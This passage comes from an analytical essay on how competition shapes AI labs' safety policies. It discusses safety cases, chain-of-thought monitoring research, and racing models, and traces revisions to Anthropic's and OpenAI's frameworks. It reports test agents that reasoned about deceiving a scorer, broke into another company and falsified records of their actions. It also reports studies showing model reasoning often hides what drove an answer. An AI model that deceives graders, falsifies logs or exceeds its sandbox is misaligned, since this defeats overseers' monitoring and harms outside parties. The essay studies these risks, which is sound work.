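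The same argument would have shown which evidence should stop the tests. Once an internal team saw an agent use the internet in late May, the second claim was false and the case had failed, whether or not anyone considered the episode serious. Staff could have decided to stop without guessing how the agents might behave next.

But the people who write a safety case may share the assumption that makes it wrong. OpenAI's staff believed they had validated the sandbox, so they might have written a confident case that cited this validation as proof. A case could also become one of the rituals that Kroll and colleagues describe, if staff write it only after deciding to go ahead. A safety case is most useful when its reviewers did not build the system and can stop the work from starting.

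OpenAI's pause in training in September was an obvious occasion to use a safety case. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Publishing a safety case would let outsiders see the basis for that confidence.

### When a measurement weakens an assumption

An assumption can also weaken without an accident. Many of OpenAI's new precautions depend on the belief that a model's written reasoning reliably shows what it is doing. By 2025, researchers had measured how often it does.

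In one experiment that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

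A few months later, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and dozens of co-authors from several labs published a paper in favour of monitoring models' reasoning. They called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", because different training methods or designs could make the reasoning less informative. They wanted developers to use the method while it worked and to keep measuring whether it did.

Evidence from the Hugging Face incident then pointed the other way. OpenAI found that the agents reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, and that its monitors could detect the attack in retrospect. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, since a model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it but may find it much harder to plan a long attack with other agents without writing the plan down.

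OpenAI's retrospective result is probably too favourable, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors and then tested them on that same incident. The agents had also tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

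The incident therefore gave OpenAI good reason to use these monitors more widely, but not to assume they will work on its next model. Apollo's examination of OpenAI's models, which the company announced in November, should produce better evidence.

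## How competition shapes which assumptions labs keep

A lab can learn from tests and incidents that an assumption is false, but if it fears falling behind, it may skip the test or misread the incident. Competition changes what a lab can do without falling behind, what it has time to find out, and what its members come to believe. Only the last two effects concern the beliefs themselves.

Suppose testers want four weeks to check whether a new model behaves differently when it detects that someone is observing it. The executives agree that the check matters, but they release the model without it because a rival is about to launch. Competition has changed what the lab does, though its staff still believe the check is important. If the executives allow two weeks instead, the testers finish half the work, and the lab keeps its earlier assumptions because it never sees the rest of the evidence.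 If staff say after several such releases that the check was never necessary, competition has changed their beliefs as well.

An outsider sees much the same thing in each case, a release with incomplete testing, but the remedies differ. A law that binds every lab would help executives who already want to run the check. It would help less at a lab whose staff think the check is pointless, because they would probably treat it as a formality.

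The time available for such checks seems to be shrinking. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that pace, a month-long safety study goes out of date about twice as quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks of extra testing could halve a leading lab's lead.

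### March's model of competition for first place

March's 1991 paper contains a second model, in which organisations compete to come first. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean (its average performance) and a variance (how widely its results spread). March compared one organisation with *N* identical rivals. If it has the same mean and variance as its rivals, its chance of finishing first is 1/(*N* + 1).

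Against one rival, the organisation with the higher average result wins more than half the time, however erratic either of them is. With many rivals, the best of them will usually do much better than average, so an organisation needs an exceptional result to win. An erratic organisation gets exceptional results more often. It also gets terrible results more often, but these do it no extra harm, because in a contest for first place coming last is no worse than coming second.

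For example, the best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. An organisation with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds that value 6.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does so only 0.1% of the time, and would have to raise its average by 0.77 to return to 6.2%. Using a fixed threshold exaggerates the effect of the smaller standard deviation, because the best of ten rivals sometimes scores below 1.54. The next table lets the rivals' results vary too, and gives every organisation the same average.

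| Number of rivals | Chance of first place with a standard deviation of 1 | Chance of first place with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 2% |

March also considered what happens when organisations can choose how much their performance varies. Those with low average performance have good reason to gamble, because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and their gambling forces stronger organisations to gamble too.

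The model suggests how competition could spread beliefs about risk, although it does not include such beliefs. If labs that take risks come first more often, many of the leading labs at any time will have taken risks, and some will owe their position to luck. People who study the leaders to learn how to succeed may then conclude that taking risks is sound policy.

### Whether safety practices reduce variability

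March observed that knowledge and standard methods often make performance more reliable, which can reduce an organisation's chance of coming first even if its average improves. But if the methods prevent only bad results, the chance of coming first stays the same.

Some safety practices probably prevent disasters with little effect on a lab's best research, such as a monitor that stops a test agent from attacking another company. A rule against designs whose reasoning people can't read, like the one Balesni wanted at OpenAI, might also block a breakthrough. A delay mainly lowers the lab's average position. Competition is therefore likely to wear down broad restrictions and long delays sooner than narrow safeguards.

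One important difference is that a bad result in March's model hurts only the organisation that produces it, while a bad result at an AI lab can hurt others. OpenAI's test agents, for example, broke into another company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and possibly do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A lab that takes such a risk keeps the gains if it succeeds, but its rivals and the public share the losses if it fails. It may therefore take more risk than they would accept, and coming first would not protect it from a large enough disaster.

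March's result also depends on how much better it is to come first than second. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI says it wants an industry in which many companies succeed, rather than a race with one winner. If several labs can prosper, each may care more about not coming last, and March found that variability is a disadvantage in that kind of contest.

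### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race that can end in disaster for everyone. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes the disaster.

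A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers the rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake so long as:

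*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can take full precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it must give up to get ahead.

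Every team in this model knows how dangerous its choices are, so it mostly describes what competition allows labs to do. But a lab's enmity toward its rivals can depend on what it believes about them. A lab that thinks its rivals are more reckless than they are will give up more safety than the facts justify.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Safety frameworks show which precautions labs were willing to promise while they competed, and when. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, similar to the biosafety levels used for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. The company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, and to resume only when the safeguards were adequate. It said it could imagine loosening these rules because of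 someone else's conduct only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic said a year's experience had shown that it needed a more flexible approach. It would now test for the effects of new training techniques once six months' worth of improvements had accumulated, instead of every three months. The new version also widened the exception concerning other developers. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

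In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for more advanced help with chemical and biological weapons, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later, Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

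Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause for that reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

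Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that stopping training wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

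Inconclusive tests are a good reason to replace sharp thresholds but not to drop the pause, because a lab that is less sure what its models can do has more reason to stop. The argument for dropping the pause therefore depends almost entirely on competition.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, worked at the company from October 2024 until about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he lists the lost pledge among the safety policies that he says gave way to competitive pressure. He also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards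 self-improving AI as desirable.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a test version of its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

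The second version, released in April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels and based them on what a model could do. It required safeguards before releasing a model with high capability, and also during development if the capability was critical. Its main categories were now biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that through other policies, such as its rules for users.

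The second version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, adjust its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully add to the danger, and announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

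Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework no longer required it to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and that OpenAI had left this off its list of changes. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that the framework covers only a small share of AI risks and lets the chief executive release even very dangerous systems.

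After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its rules on monitoring and security alerts. It announced these changes in August 2026 in its reports on the incident, rather than in a new version of the framework.

### Learning, drift or the same beliefs

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test that could help distinguish learning from drift towards danger. If a lab is learning, its policy revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to rivals.

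The timeline below lists the policies alongside safety evidence and market events. Some of the later incidents come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date | Safety policy | Safety evidence | Market event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy promises a pause if safeguards fall behind | | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework | | |
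| October 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 widens the exception for rivals | A year's use of version 1 | |
| January 2025 | | | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap reasoning model |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.1 adds thresholds | | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version adds a clause on rivals | | OpenAI releases o3 the next day |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.2 narrows a security standard, and level 3 safeguards begin | Tests can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with weapons | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 |
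| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 drops the pause pledge | | Anthropic raises $30 billion |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic three breaches | |
| August 2026 | OpenAI tightens monitoring and alerts | Meta discloses that its Muse model broke into another company | |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | Google discloses that Gemini broke into three companies in May | |
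| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits for the industry | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

The provisions on rivals fit the prediction for drift. In 2023, Anthropic's exception covered only an extreme emergency. In 2024 it covered any rival with inadequate safeguards, and in 2026 the company made a pause depend on its lead over rivals. OpenAI added its own clause three months after DeepSeek's release showed how close competitors were.

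Other changes look more like learning. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when its tests left doubt about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. A lab may therefore learn from evidence about its models while becoming less willing to stop because of it.

Version 2.2 fits neither prediction well. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to comply, so the event closest in time to the change was its own deadline. The change could have come from competition, if the company was unwilling to delay a product, or from a judgement that the original standard was unrealistic, and the dates don't show which.

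The timeline is weak evidence because there are only a few versions to compare, and competitive events in AI are so common that almost any revision will follow one. If important competitive events happen at random about once a month, a revision unrelated to competition still has a 63% chance of following one within a month. Some events are also hard to classify. For example, the Hugging Face attack was evidence about safety, but it also damaged the reputation of Anthropic's main rival.

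In a careful version of the test, people who don't know the dates would judge whether each change made a policy stricter or looser. Others would list the safety and market events without seeing the changes. Researchers could then check whether looser wording follows market events more often than stricter wording does.

Both of Barkett and colleagues' readings leave out the possibility that a lab's beliefs stayed the same while conditions changed. In July 2023, two months before the first version of the policy, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic's founders already believed that leading on safety required building advanced models. Someone who believed this and expected other labs and governments to adopt similar rules could promise in 2023 to pause. If she later stopped expecting them to do so, she could drop the promise without changing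 her view of the danger or of Anthropic's purpose.

If Anthropic dropped its binding pause only because conditions changed, it will probably restore it once its rivals accept one. If it refuses, that would suggest that the company has also come to care less about pausing or to see less need for it.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still thinks AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the 2023 policy, the trigger for a pause was a gap between a model's tested abilities and the lab's safeguards. The new trigger is a change in the company's belief that AI can be built safely. If that belief is entrenched, evidence that would have caused a pause under the old policy may no longer cause one.

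### The case for influence by example

Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier partly by citing its influence on other labs. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy and shows that a company can be careful and still succeed. Competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes other labs to match it.

Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

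Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies it, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter that is otherwise highly critical of the company, gives one example: Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead.

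The spread of safety frameworks is the best historical evidence for his claim. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some might have published frameworks anyway. Labs may also copy looser rules. OpenAI's clause on rivals appeared six months after Anthropic's wider exception, though OpenAI could have thought of it independently.

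thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic sets two examples at once. By racing to build superintelligence, it encourages rivals to race as well as to adopt its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, which thezvi thinks they are, this is a bad bargain. He adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

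### Amodei's call to slow down

The best recent test of influence by example began in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

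He proposed that labs let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI, and the company reached agreements with outside assessors in November. This is good evidence that one lab's promise can affect another's. However, OpenAI also had to restore confidence after the attack, and its assessors may speak less freely with staff than METR's can at Anthropic.

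Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and signing it did not commit Meta or Nvidia to a slower pace. The two companies also had different interests, since Meta builds its own models while Nvidia sells chips that many labs depend on.

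By 30 November Anthropic had gone further by moving the start of its next model's initial training from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

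Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

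Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a serious problem. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. If a delay of that length doesn't hurt a lab's share price, labs may have more room for caution than their executives assume.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström considers the waiting period far too short. He supposes that AI self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait per generation would then add 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every lab would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, instead wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

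The difference between the two waiting periods suggests how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if it acts alone. Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He therefore accepts that leading by example has limits. This may not be a new belief, since Anthropic has asked for regulation since at least 2023.

### Zarkesh's objection

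Zarkesh's letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, explains how the belief in influence by example might persist despite contrary evidence. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as its staff think better of their competitors, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, especially Altman.

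He says this also happens to individuals. People who joined Anthropic to do good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and colleagues who share a bias make it harder to see. Zarkesh writes that he didn't recognise how much motivated reasoning he had done until he left. Financial interest may add to the effect. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees became millionaires after it went public.

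In the racing model, this distrust is a form of enmity. If a leading lab distrusts its rivals more than they deserve, it thinks it has less room for safety. Distrust may also weaken the lab's influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes Zarkesh's argument that a lab can hardly set an example for rivals it has alienated.

Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI may be both convenient and true, and Anthropic had evidence for it, including the resignations of 2024 and the attack on Hugging Face. Zarkesh's views changed during three months of conversations with people at other labs and in the media, so he may have absorbed their assumptions as he once absorbed Anthropic's. He gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its recent sacrifices and says its employees and leaders sincerely want to do good. His argument is strongest as a reason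 for Anthropic's staff to ask what a rival would have to do to earn their trust.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says he wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and stay within them until people can understand and monitor AI better. OpenAI later said it had been making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

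Zarkesh calls the disclosure a sincere conciliatory gesture, though he accepts that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would benefit competitively. He considers Amodei's brief mention of it dismissive. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports the mention more favourably, as praise for a step towards a common measure. The article adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

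In the racing model, teams become more dangerous as they learn more about each other's capabilities, which is a further reason for caution. Publishing perplexity alone could show a lab how far behind it is and tempt it to cut corners on safety. But the teams in the model can't make binding agreements, and OpenAI says it wants such agreements. Its proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.
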